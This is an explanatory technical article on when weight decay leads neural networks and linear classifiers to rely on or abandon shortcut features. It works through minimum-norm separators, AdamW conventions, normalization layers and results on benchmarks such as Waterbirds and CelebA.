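# When Weight Decay Removes a Shortcut from a Neural Network and When It Keeps It

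## Weight decay, shortcuts and what a low-norm solution is

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures the network's errors on the training examples. Weight decay, a common training setting, also shrinks every weight towards zero by a small fraction at each step. Its traditional purpose is to limit overfitting, in which a network fits its training data closely but fails on new data.

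A network that relies on a shortcut fails in a different way. It can do well on new examples from the same source as the training data, but it fails when conditions change, because the property it relies on was correlated with the right answer in training but didn't determine it. Weight decay doesn't directly distinguish such a property from the intended one. It penalizes the size of the weights, so its effect on a shortcut depends on whether the shortcut or the intended solution needs smaller weights.

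### Core features, shortcuts and groups

Suppose a network has to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The bird's appearance is the core feature, because the bird itself determines the label. If most waterbirds in the training photographs appear in front of water, the background also predicts the label, making it a spurious feature, or shortcut. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built such a dataset, Waterbirds, by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds.

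Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are the majority groups, where the shortcut and label agree, and the other two are the minority groups. The correlation strength, ρ, is the share of training examples on which the shortcut and label agree. At ρ = 0.95, a model that looks only at the background gets 95% of photographs with the same mix of groups right, but every minority photograph wrong. Average accuracy doesn't show this failure, so researchers compute the accuracy of each group and report the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy.

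Worst-group accuracy is an indirect measure of shortcut reliance. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) point out in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that groups in real datasets can differ in more than their shortcut, for instance in how many wrong labels they contain. Training accuracy is an even worse guide, because a large network can memorize individual images. It can fit a photograph of a landbird on water using some detail unique to that photograph, such as the shape of a wave, so a model that otherwise relies on the background can still reach perfect training accuracy.

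The training objective also matters. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all examples. Reweighting divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data, so that small groups count as much as large ones. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Reweighting and group DRO both require a group label for each training example.

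### What λ means in an L2 penalty and in AdamW

Write w for the weights, L(w) for the training loss, η for the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and λ for the strength of weight decay. An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The gradient of that term is λw. One step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, is then

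w ← w − η∇L(w) − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w).

With an L2 penalty of coefficient λ and learning rate η, each SGD step shrinks every weight by the factor 1 − ηλ and then moves it to reduce the loss. Weight decay in its original form shrinks the weights directly in the step, with no penalty in the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, restate the known result that the two are equivalent for SGD. If λ instead denotes the decay rate, shrinking the weights by the factor 1 − λ gives the same steps as an L2 penalty with coefficient λ/η.

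The equivalence between an L2 penalty and weight decay fails for Adam, a widely used optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are. An L2 penalty is part of the loss, so its gradient is divided too. If two weights are equal in size but one typically has gradients a hundred times larger, the penalty pulls that one towards zero about a hundred times less strongly. Loshchilov and Hutter's remedy, AdamW, applies the division only to the gradient of the loss without the penalty, and separately shrinks all weights by the same fraction. This is called decoupled weight decay, and they prove that no L2 coefficient makes Adam reproduce it.

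They also work out a simplified case in which each weight's divisor, s_i, stays fixed. Decoupled decay then amounts to a penalty on the sum of s_i·w_i², which is heavier for weights with large gradients. AdamW's divisors change constantly in practice, so the result is only a guide, but it suggests that the solution AdamW favours need not be the one with the smallest ordinary norm.

Even the name AdamW covers two conventions. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) notes that the original multiplies the weights by 1 − λ at each step, whereas the PyTorch software library multiplies them by 1 − ηλ. With PyTorch's default settings, η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, weight decay removes one part in 100,000 of a weight per step, but the same λ would remove one part in 100 under the original convention. Some papers also write the penalty as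 λ‖w‖², without the half, which doubles the pull toward zero for the same λ.

Even when two runs have the same product ηλ, their weights can shrink at different rates. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, tracked the squared norm of small networks under AdamW after they had fitted their training data. In a one-layer transformer, the squared norm fell at about 0.24 times 2ηλ, the rate that theory gives for SGD when the loss gradient is small. Across four architectures, the factor ranged from about 0.18 to 0.37. Part of the reason is that Adam divides by a running estimate of gradient size, which keeps its steps large even where gradients are small, and those steps counteract the shrinkage. A λ of 0.1 can therefore shrink weights at very different rates in different papers.

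### Choosing among perfect fits, or preventing one

Large networks usually have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, so many different settings of the weights reach zero training error. One setting may classify by the bird, while another may classify by the background and memorize the exceptions. Both fit the training labels equally well, so something else in the training procedure has to determine which one the network learns. A very small λ can do this because the penalty, though too weak to spoil the fit, still favours the smaller norm among perfect fits.

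*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) describes how this selection unfolds over time. It studies gradient flow, the idealized limit of training with infinitely small steps, as λ goes to zero. At first the weights follow the path they would have taken without decay, until they reach a connected set of points where the loss has stopped falling. They then drift along that set in the direction that reduces the norm. The drift begins at a time of order 1/λ, so halving λ doubles the wait. An experiment with a small λ and a short training run may therefore end before any selection has happened, in which case a null result is uninformative.

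The theorem guarantees only that the drift lowers the norm from where the fast phase ended, not that it reaches the smallest norm available anywhere. It also requires the path without decay to stay bounded, which excludes classification problems in which the model can separate the classes perfectly. Those problems need a separate treatment, given below.

When λ is large, the weights needed for a perfect fit increase the penalty by more than they reduce the training loss, so the model gets some examples wrong or nearly wrong. Which examples these are depends on the training objective.

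The choice of objective hardly matters when a model can reach zero loss on every example. A model with zero loss everywhere minimizes the plain average, the reweighted average and the worst group's loss at once, a point Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues make about ERM and group DRO. When strong weight decay prevents zero loss, the objectives can favor different models. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training examples are in the minority group, and two models have equal norm, so the penalty favors neither. Model A gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong. Model B gets a tenth of each group wrong. If the loss counts errors, ERM selects A, which has a 5% error rate against B's 10%. Group DRO and reweighting both select B, because A gets the whole minority group wrong and these objectives give that group more weight than ERM does.

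The value of λ at which weight decay switches between these two effects depends on the model, the data and the optimizer. The practical sign of the switch is that training accuracy no longer reaches 100%.

### The smallest norm and the widest margin

For linear classifiers, mathematicians know exactly which solution a vanishing λ selects. A linear classifier computes the score w·x, a weighted sum of the input's features, and predicts the label y = +1 or y = −1 from its sign. The margin of an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right. The minimum-norm separator is the solution of

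minimize ‖w‖² subject to y_i(w·x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The smallest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least one is also the maximum-margin classifier, the one that keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. If a weight vector of length one has smallest margin m on the data, raising that margin to one means multiplying the vector by 1/m, which gives it norm 1/m. A direction with smallest margin 0.5 needs norm 2, and a direction with smallest margin 0.1 needs norm 10, so the direction with the widest margin needs the smallest norm. *Iterative regularization in classification via hinge loss diagonal descent* (2022) relates this to regression, where the goal is also the smallest solution but the constraints are equations instead of inequalities.

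Whether a solution has a low norm depends partly on the scale of the features it uses. A feature that takes the values +3 and −3 reaches margin one with a weight of 1/3, while a feature with values +1 and −1 needs a weight of 1. Changing the units of one input can therefore change which solution has the lower norm, even though the task is the same. By definition, a low norm does not imply that a solution relies on the property that determines the label.

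*Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, by Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, links weight decay to the maximum-margin separator. It considers minimizing the training loss plus a weight penalty of strength λ on separable data, meaning data that some linear classifier gets entirely right. Under the logistic loss, the usual loss for such classifiers, the solution grows without limit as λ goes to zero, but its direction tends to that of the maximum-margin separator. The proof depends on how quickly the loss falls as the margin grows. Under the exponential loss, an example with margin z contributes e^(−z). If we scale two unit vectors with smallest margins 0.5 and 0.4 by a factor of 100, their worst examples contribute e^(−50) and e^(−40), a ratio of about 22,000. At that scale the vector with the wider margin has the lower total loss on any dataset of up to 22,000 examples, and its advantage keeps growing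 at larger scales. A loss that falls only like 1/z lacks this property, and the theorem does not cover it.

The result concerns the limit as λ vanishes. With any fixed positive λ, the penalized solution is generally not the maximum-margin one, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) remark in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) builds on a version of the result for neural networks, in which the global optima of the penalized problem reach the largest margin possible for weights of a given norm as λ vanishes. Training a deep network may well not reach a global optimum.

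Plain gradient descent, without weight decay, tends towards the same linear solution. On separable data the logistic loss has no minimum at any finite w, because doubling a correct separator always lowers the loss. Soudry and colleagues prove that the weights grow roughly like ŵ·log t, where t is the number of steps and ŵ is the minimum-norm separator. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the late stage of training as a growing norm and a slow rotation towards the maximum-margin direction. The loss falls like 1/t, but for almost all datasets the error in direction falls only like 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly halves that error. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) extends the connection to other decreasing convex losses, showing that gradient descent converges to a direction exactly when the penalized solutions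 do, and that the two directions are the same.

In the linear case, a run with λ = 0 is therefore not a neutral control, because it drifts towards the solution that a tiny λ would select. A small difference between this run and one with weight decay does not show that the norm is irrelevant, since both may be moving towards the same low-norm solution. The result is also specific to gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues stress that adaptive methods such as Adam have a different bias.

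### Layers whose scale does not matter

Most modern networks contain normalization layers, and these complicate any talk of low norm. Batch normalization subtracts from each unit's input its mean over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. If someone multiplies the weights just before that layer by ten, the mean and the standard deviation grow tenfold too, and the output stays the same. The function is scale-invariant in those weights. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, drew out what follows for weight decay. For any constant c > 0, and with w = ru, where r is the norm of w and u has length one:

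L(cw) = L(w), and therefore ∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c;

w − η∇L(w) = r[u − (η/r²)∇L(u)].

In a scale-invariant layer with weights w and norm r, only the direction u = w/r affects the output, and it moves as if the learning rate were η/r², called the effective learning rate. When decay halves the norm, the function does not change, but the next steps turn the direction four times as fast. Without decay, each step makes w longer because the gradient of a scale-invariant loss is perpendicular to w, and the effective learning rate falls towards zero.

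So the penalty does not make the function simpler in these layers. Van Laarhoven tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by rescaling the weights to length one after every update. With this rescaling, λ had almost no effect on test error, except at large values.

Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, give the exact effective step size for SGD with decay, η/((1 − ηλ)r²), and a law for how it changes over time. Decay increases the effective step size, while growth of the norm reduces it. In a simplified linear model with constant η and λ, they prove that this balance is unstable, so the effective step size keeps oscillating instead of settling.

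The output layer usually has no normalization after it, so the norm of its weights still affects the network's output. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) compares the output layer with two scale-invariant layers in the same network, at a learning rate of 0.03 and with λ between 0.01 and 0.1. The norms of the scale-invariant layers fell much further than that of the output layer. A large drop in a network's total norm may therefore come mostly from weights whose size doesn't affect what the network computes.

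Kosson and colleagues describe how, under AdamW, the norm of a weight matrix settles where shrinkage and gradient steps cancel. For learning rate η and weight decay λ, the final norm is proportional to √(η/λ), so quadrupling λ halves it, whatever features the network has learned. The relative size of each update settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ), and they conclude that weight decay acts mainly as a second learning-rate setting.

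In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) argue that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regularizer, in image networks or in language models. Their evidence includes image networks that started with different learning rates and reached the same training loss and weight norm, but had different test errors. They propose that weight decay stops the weights from growing, which keeps the loss from falling to zero and maintains the noise in SGD, and that this noise leads training to better solutions.

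Two recent papers report other effects of weight decay. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, show that it slows the rise in the curvature of the loss during training, which they regard as separate from its role in selecting features. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, find that language models pretrained with stronger decay gain more from later fine-tuning, sometimes despite performing worse before it.

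These studies concern average test error, stability and adaptability rather than shortcuts, so they do not refute the idea that decay selects the feature that needs the smaller weight norm. They do mean that the idea needs stronger evidence, because if a shortcut fades as λ rises in a network with batch normalization, the cause could be the smaller norm or the higher effective learning rate.

### Three questions for every case

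We first need to establish whether the solution that uses the core feature or the one that uses the shortcut has the lower norm. The comparison is fair only if both solutions fit the training data equally well and the norm includes only weights whose scale affects the output.

A description of how weight decay affects the shortcut needs to give the optimizer, a range of λ and the training accuracy. The training accuracy shows whether decay influenced which perfect fit to the training data the network reached, or prevented a perfect fit.

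Finally, studies differ in how well their evidence supports the norm as the explanation. A proof for a linear model is strong but narrow evidence. The next strongest is a measurement of both solutions' norms in a trained network, particularly if the experimenters also changed the norm directly or held the effective learning rate fixed. A correlation between λ and worst-group accuracy alone is the weakest, because several other mechanisms could produce it.

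## Linear classifiers: when the smallest perfect fit uses the shortcut

On separable data, a linear classifier with a vanishing λ converges to the minimum-norm separator. It therefore relies on the shortcut when using the shortcut and memorizing the minority examples takes less squared weight than fitting every training example through the core feature. This can happen if the core feature is noisy, because then relying on it also leaves many examples to memorize. It can also happen if the core feature is perfectly reliable but so small that using it takes a large weight.

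### A noisy core feature

Sagawa and colleagues analysed the noisy case in their 2020 paper on overparameterization, the use of models with more weights than they need to fit the training data. In their setup, each input has three parts. The core feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and variance σ_core², where y is the label (+1 or −1). The shortcut is a number with mean a and variance σ_spu², where a equals y in the majority groups and −y in the minority groups. The third part is N numbers that carry no information about y or a, each with variance σ_noise²/N.

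Those N numbers make memorization possible. When N is much larger than the number of training examples, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular, and each has a squared length close to σ_noise². Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the classifier's weights therefore raises that example's score and hardly changes the other scores. For each example memorized this way, raising the score by one unit adds about 1/σ_noise² to the squared norm of the weights.

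Write n for the number of training examples and n_min for the number in the minority groups. With positive constants γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃, Sagawa and colleagues prove two bounds:

some separator that ignores the core feature has ‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂·n_min/σ_noise²;

every separator that ignores the shortcut has ‖w‖² ≥ γ₃·n/σ_noise².

The shortcut has so little noise that a fixed weight on it, γ₁, gives every majority example a margin of at least one. The shortcut solution has to memorize only the minority examples, so its norm grows with their number. If σ_core is 1, the core feature has the wrong sign for about 16% of the examples in every group, and a larger weight on it pushes those examples further to the wrong side. A classifier that ignores the shortcut therefore has to memorize a constant fraction of the whole training set, and its norm grows with the total number of examples, n. When n_min is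 small enough compared with n, the shortcut solution has the lower norm.

These bounds cover only classifiers that ignore one of the two features entirely. Theorem 1 of the same paper covers all separators, including mixtures. It requires that

- the majority groups make up at least 2000/2001 of the training data, and the minority groups contain at least 100 examples;
- σ_core² ≥ 1, σ_spu² ≤ 1/(16 log(100·n_maj)) and σ_noise² ≤ n_maj/600², where n_maj is the number of majority examples;
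- N is larger than some threshold N₀.

Under these conditions, with high probability over the draw of the training data, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing. The theorem also shows that reweighted logistic regression has a worst-group error below 1/4, as the groups grow without limit, when there are no noise features (N = 0), σ_core² = 1, the shortcut is noiseless and the majority share is exactly 2000/2001. Without noise features, the model is too small to memorize the training data, so relying on the shortcut would leave it with a high loss on the minority groups.

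The conditions are extreme, since together they imply at least 200,000 majority examples, and at that size the standard deviation of the shortcut can be no more than about 0.06. The paper's simulations show a similar pattern in a milder setting, with 3,000 examples, ρ = 0.9 and a core feature with 100 times the variance of the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues trained reweighted logistic regression on varying numbers of random nonlinear features of the input. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit the training data, while very large models levelled off at about 55%. Large models did best when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise centred on zero, or when the groups were equal in size.

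The core feature is noisy, so the shortcut adds information about the label in the training distribution. ERM would use the shortcut even with unlimited data and no preference for small norms, so its use under ERM doesn't show that this preference is responsible. Under reweighting, all four groups count equally, so a no longer predicts y, and the classifier with the lowest expected reweighted loss ignores the shortcut. If a large model still uses the shortcut under reweighting, the preference for a small norm is a much better explanation.

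### Why reweighting does not change the limit

Theorem 1 holds for both ERM and reweighting because they lead to the same separator as λ goes to zero. The minimum-norm problem requires a margin of at least one on every training example and does not include group weights.

For an example with a large margin z, the logistic loss is close to e^(−z), so multiplying the loss of minority examples by 2,000 relative to the majority has the same effect as lowering their margins by log 2,000, or about 7.6. That is a large reduction when typical margins are around 5. But as λ shrinks, the margins grow without limit while the reduction stays at 7.6, so the effect of reweighting on the direction of the learned weights disappears.

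At a fixed positive λ, the margins stay finite and the example weights can affect the solution. The same researchers' λ sweeps on image data cover this case. Deleting majority examples differs from reweighting them because each deletion removes a constraint and can change the minimum-norm separator.

### A reliable core feature with a small signal

Most image benchmarks resemble a different case, in which the core feature determines the label without error. Here, a strong correlation between the shortcut and the label is not enough to make the classifier use the shortcut. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts from a dataset with two features, a core feature equal to y and a shortcut equal to +B or −B. Any shortcut weight that raises the margin of majority examples lowers the margin of minority examples by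 the same amount, so the core weight would have to grow to compensate. The minimum-norm separator therefore gives the shortcut no weight, however close ρ is to 1, as long as each class has at least one minority example.

The classifier cannot memorize examples in that dataset. The following illustration makes memorizing possible by giving each example its own noise direction, of squared length 1 and perpendicular to all the others. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy. The core feature equals c·y, with c = 0.1, and the shortcut has size 1. There are k minority examples, and the classifier fits the majority examples without using their noise directions.

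Using the core feature alone requires a weight of 1/c = 10, which has a squared norm of 1/c² = 100. Using the shortcut alone requires a weight of 1, which gives every majority example a margin of 1 and every minority example a margin of −1. Raising each minority example's margin to 1 then requires a contribution of 2 from its noise direction, which adds 4 to the squared norm. With k minority examples, the shortcut plus memorization has a squared norm of 1 + 4k, which is 41 for k = 10 and 121 for k = 30.

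The true minimum blends the two. Let the shortcut supply a share s of a majority example's margin and the core feature the remaining 1 − s. A minority example gets (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s from the two features, so its noise direction has to supply 2s, at a cost of 4s². The squared norm is

‖w‖² = 100(1 − s)² + (1 + 4k)s²,

and setting its derivative to zero gives s = 100/(101 + 4k). A new minority example has a noise direction on which the classifier has put no weight, so its score in favour of the right label is 1 − 2s.

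| Minority examples k | Core alone | Shortcut plus memorization | Cheapest blend | Shortcut share s | Score of a new minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 41 | 29.1 | 0.71 | −0.42 (wrong) |
| 24 | 100 | 97 | 49.2 | 0.51 | −0.02 (wrong) |
| 25 | 100 | 101 | 50.2 | 0.50 | +0.005 (right) |
| 30 | 100 | 121 | 54.8 | 0.45 | +0.10 (right) |

Let P be the weight penalty of the pure core solution and Q that of the pure shortcut solution. The best share for the shortcut is s = P/(P + Q), which is greater than one half when P is greater than Q. The score on new minority examples changes sign at P = Q, so comparing the two penalties predicts whether the classifier gets these examples right, even though neither pure solution is the minimum.

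Fitting the majority without noise is a mild simplification. When the classifier can also use the noise directions of 1,000 majority examples, the scores for k = 10 and k = 30 become −0.41 and +0.11.

In this illustration, the result depends on the number of minority examples, not their share of the data. Memorizing ten minority examples adds the same squared norm to the weights whether there are a hundred majority examples or a hundred thousand. Collecting more data at the same ρ raises k, and eventually the core solution has the smaller norm. If the core feature is noisy, collecting more data doesn't help, because the squared norms of both solutions grow in proportion to the dataset. The result also depends on the size of the core signal. At c = 0.2 the core solution has a squared norm of 25 instead of 100, and seven minority examples are enough for the classifier to get new ones right.

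A larger λ makes matters worse here under ERM. Suppose the penalty limits the squared norm to 10, and 10 of 1,000 training examples belong to the minority. A classifier that uses only the core feature then has a margin of only 0.32 on every example and an average logistic loss of 0.55. One that uses only the shortcut has a margin of 3.2 on majority examples and an average loss of 0.07, even though it gets every minority example wrong.

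### A theorem with random noise, and its experiments

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, prove a result of this kind for random noise. Their inputs have d coordinates: a shortcut equal to +B or −B with B > 1, a core feature equal to y, and d − 2 independent standard normal numbers. Each example's noise vector has a squared length of about d, so raising one minority score by 2 adds about 4/d to the squared norm of the weights. In the proof, they construct a classifier that puts no weight on the core feature and has a squared norm of roughly 1/B² + 4k/d, the same form as 1 + 4k in the illustration.

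The theorem states that there are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ with the following property. If n > N₀, k < n/10, d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n) and B > C₂·√(d/k), then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

B·w_shortcut > w_core.

The shortcut then contributes more to each score than the core feature does. The scores of new minority examples centre on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy on them is at most 50%. Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut contributes more by showing that every separator relying at least as much on the core feature as on the shortcut has a larger norm than the one they constructed.

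The theorem allows d to be smaller than n, so the smallest perfect fit can use the shortcut even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. However, the constants in the proof put C₁ above five million, so the guarantee applies only when there are more than five million noise coordinates for each minority example. The proof isn't designed to find the smallest constants that would work, but the experiments are far below the size it covers, so they are separate evidence.

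In the main experiment, Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with ρ = 0.9, B = 10 and d = 300, and tested it on data with ρ = 0.1. The classifier fitted the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy was below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the data. Early in training, accuracy on new examples was about 90% in the majority groups and about 30% in the minority groups.

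It isn't clear that the norm explains this result. With about 100 minority examples, the rough formula gives 0.01 + 400/300, or about 1.34, for the shortcut with memorization, compared with 1 for the core feature alone. The formula ignores interference between noise vectors, which would tend to increase the norm needed for memorization. The core feature therefore appears to give the smaller-norm solution at these sizes, and the classifier may not have reached the minimum-norm separator yet.

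Nagarajan and colleagues describe how that can happen and call it statistical skew. Early in training, all examples have a similar loss, so the gradient increases the shortcut weight in proportion to 2ρ − 1. The gradients then shrink exponentially as the margins grow, so undoing that early increase takes a very long time. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's falls at the 1/log t rate described earlier, with a larger constant when ρ is larger. Their proof covers continuous-time gradient descent on the exponential loss, for data on which the minimum-norm separator ignores the shortcut.

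They also isolated this effect in neural networks. Starting from a dataset with equal numbers of majority and minority images, they copied the majority images until the ratio was ten to one. Copies add no new constraints, so they cannot change the minimum-norm separator of a linear model. Networks trained with the copies still relied more on the shortcut, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Where slow convergence is the cause, a little weight decay should help, because it gives training a finite solution to converge to.

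Puli and colleagues tested weight decay on their linear task with d = 800, where the rough formula gives 0.51 for the shortcut with memorization, about half the value for the core feature. They used AdamW and found that a coefficient of 10⁻⁸ brought test accuracy to about 50%, better than no weight decay. Smaller coefficients made little difference, and larger ones gave lower accuracy than no decay. They attribute the harm from larger coefficients to the limit on the norm, because a classifier with limited norm can reach a lower loss through the shortcut and noise than through the core feature. The small improvement at 10⁻⁸ is consistent with slow convergence, since a tiny penalty may have brought the classifier closer to the minimum-norm separator, which still relies heavily on the shortcut. However, they did not report the norms of the competing solutions, and AdamW does not necessarily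 favour the smallest ordinary norm.

### Why the core feature can become more expensive with more data

In the illustration, the weight penalty for fitting the core feature is 100 however many examples there are. Nagarajan and colleagues found that on image data this penalty grows with the number of examples. They split the MNIST handwritten digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and computed the minimum-norm separator on random nonlinear features of the images. Its norm rose with the number of training images, and they found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. They suspect this happens because larger samples contain more rare, difficult images, but they leave the explanation open.

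This growth gives the shortcut an advantage. Let w_all be the smallest weight vector that uses only core features and gives every training example a margin of at least one, and let w_min be the smallest that does so for just the minority examples. Because the minority is a small part of the data, ‖w_min‖ is much smaller than ‖w_all‖. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a geometric skew. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the majority and core features mainly for the minority.

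Their proof turns the gap into a bound on the shortcut weight v. Take a shortcut equal to +1 or −1. Combining it with w_min gives a separator with a squared norm of at most 1 + 4‖w_min‖², provided that w_min also leaves the majority examples on the right side of the boundary. A separator with a shortcut weight v below 1 gets at most v of each margin from the shortcut, so its core weights must supply at least 1 − v on every example, and their norm is at least (1 − v)‖w_all‖. The minimum-norm separator can't cost more than the combined one, so

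v ≥ 1 − √(1 + 4‖w_min‖²)/‖w_all‖.

For example, if ‖w_all‖ is 20 and ‖w_min‖ is 2, the shortcut weight is at least 0.79. Reversing the shortcut on an example with margin 1 lowers its margin to about −0.6 or lower, so the classifier gets it wrong. In the illustration with noise directions, memorizing the minority through noise alone gives ‖w_min‖² = k, and the squared norm of the combined separator is again 1 + 4k.

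v is also at most ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1. As ρ falls towards 0.5, fitting the minority requires almost as large a weight norm as fitting the whole dataset, so this bound approaches zero. In a test on the digits, Nagarajan and colleagues added a shortcut coordinate and reversed its correlation with the label at test time. The maximum-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily as they raised ρ in the training data from 0.5 to 1. They offer the same geometric explanation for failures of deep networks, but the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

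Puli and colleagues object that a positive shortcut weight doesn't have to cause errors. With d = 200 and 1,000 training examples, they show a linear classifier that gives weight to the shortcut and still reaches 100% test accuracy. The classifier in the k = 30 row of the table above has a shortcut share of 0.45 and likewise classifies new minority examples correctly. The useful comparison is between the shortcut's contribution and the core feature's, as in their theorem.

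### Is the preference for wide margins to blame?

Puli and colleagues conclude that maximizing the smallest margin is the wrong goal when the core feature determines the label. A maximum-margin classifier can have large margins in the majority groups and small ones in the minority groups. They propose aiming for the same margin on every example instead. In their linear task with d < n, they prove that any linear classifier with exactly equal margins puts weight on the core feature alone. It must satisfy n equations with only d weights, and random noise can't cancel the shortcut's contribution on all n examples.

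They tested four loss functions that push the model towards equal margins, an approach they call margin control. Each loss falls as the margin grows to a certain point, then rises. Two modify the logistic loss, and the other two add a penalty on the size of the model's output f(x), either log(1 + f(x)²) or f(x)². On the linear task with d = 300, where ordinary training had failed after 50,000 passes, models trained with these losses reached perfect or nearly perfect test accuracy within 5,000 to 10,000 passes.

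The penalty on f(x)² comes from *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020), which trained a network with 500 hidden units on two curved, interlocking classes of points in a plane. When a small shift made the classes separable by a straight line, with a narrow gap, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Adding weight decay did not make the network use the vertical coordinate, and neither did dropout, batch normalization, Adam or longer training.

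They explain the neglect through the gradient. Under the logistic loss, the gradient from an example with margin z is scaled by 1/(1 + e^z), which is 0.5 at margin 0 and about 0.007 at margin 5. Once one feature has given most examples a large margin, little gradient remains for learning another. For a linearized network with two weakly coupled features, trained with an L2 penalty, they prove that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the final response to the weaker one. The neglect therefore occurs despite weight decay.

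Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the weights with one on the outputs. Weight decay imposes a penalty of 1/c² for one unit of output from a feature of size c, so it penalizes the use of small features more, whereas an output penalty is the same whichever feature produces the output. In the illustration above, weight decay penalizes the core feature a hundred times as heavily as the shortcut per squared unit of output, and the output penalty removes that difference.

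The output penalty doesn't necessarily remove the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues tested it on Colored MNIST, a digit task in which colour predicts the label in training but mostly predicts the opposite label at test time. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, out of a maximum of 75% set by label noise. When they showed the trained network colour without any digit, its accuracy was 9.4%, the same as after ordinary training. The network had still learned the colour, but its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh them. They chose the settings using the test data, as is usual for this task, so the result shows what the penalty can do but doesn't estimate how well it would perform in practice.

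On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for blond hair, they report that worst-group accuracy rose from 40% to 83% with a version of the penalty tuned separately for each class. Much of that gain depends on the baseline. When Puli and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay of ordinary training by worst-group accuracy on validation data, it reached 72.8%, against 81.4% with the output penalty. On Waterbirds, the figures were 70.8% and 80.5%. Each figure is an average over only two runs.

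Weight decay may have contributed to the stronger baseline. Puli and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay on CelebA. Ordinary training exceeded 60% with only two of them, whereas margin control exceeded 70% with all eight. They suggest that a large learning rate and strong decay together keep the margins from growing, much as margin control does. In their best ordinary run, the loss stayed near 0.4 in both the majority and minority groups. But the run they compare it with used the same weight decay and a tenth of the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show what weight decay contributes.

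Their explanation fits one result better than gradient starvation does. Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem on gradient starvation assumes that different training examples are nearly perpendicular. The output penalty also works in the linear task of Puli and colleagues, even though two examples there with the same label and the same shortcut value have an inner product above 100 about half the time.

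Requiring equal margins may not remove the shortcut when the model can memorize every example. In the illustration, the smallest-norm blend already gives each training example a margin of exactly 1, so the requirement doesn't change it, and for k = 10 it still misclassifies new minority examples. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that equal-margin solutions are not unique in overparameterized models, so something else, such as weight decay, must determine which one training finds. Margin control still helped in their image experiments, which used overparameterized networks with weight decay, but their theorem doesn't explain why.

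A more direct challenge comes from Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They study a linear network with unlimited training data that falls into clusters, and the clusters in which the shortcut agrees with the label contain most of the data. The network minimizes squared error instead of the logistic loss. If the cluster centres are perpendicular, the weight on the direction of cluster j has the size

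π_j·m_j/(σ² + π_j·m_j²),

where π_j is the cluster's share of the data, m_j is the distance of its centre from the origin, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. Take m_j = 1 and σ² = 0.5. A cluster with 45% of the data then gets a weight of 0.47, and one with 5% gets 0.09. With σ² = 0.001 both weights are close to 1. The preference for the large clusters thus depends on the spread within clusters.

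Lim and colleagues then add the output penalty to the logistic loss and let its strength, here called β, grow. The relative weights converge to those of the squared-error solution, which still favours the shortcut. A short calculation shows why. A strong penalty keeps the outputs near zero, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line, log 2 − y·f/2. Adding (β/2)f² to that line gives, apart from a constant,

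(β/2)(f − y/(2β))²,

which is a squared error with the small targets +1/(2β) and −1/(2β). A very strong output penalty therefore turns classification into least-squares regression. In experiments with a small nonlinear network on four clusters in a plane, the boundary at β = 1 was close to the squared-error one.

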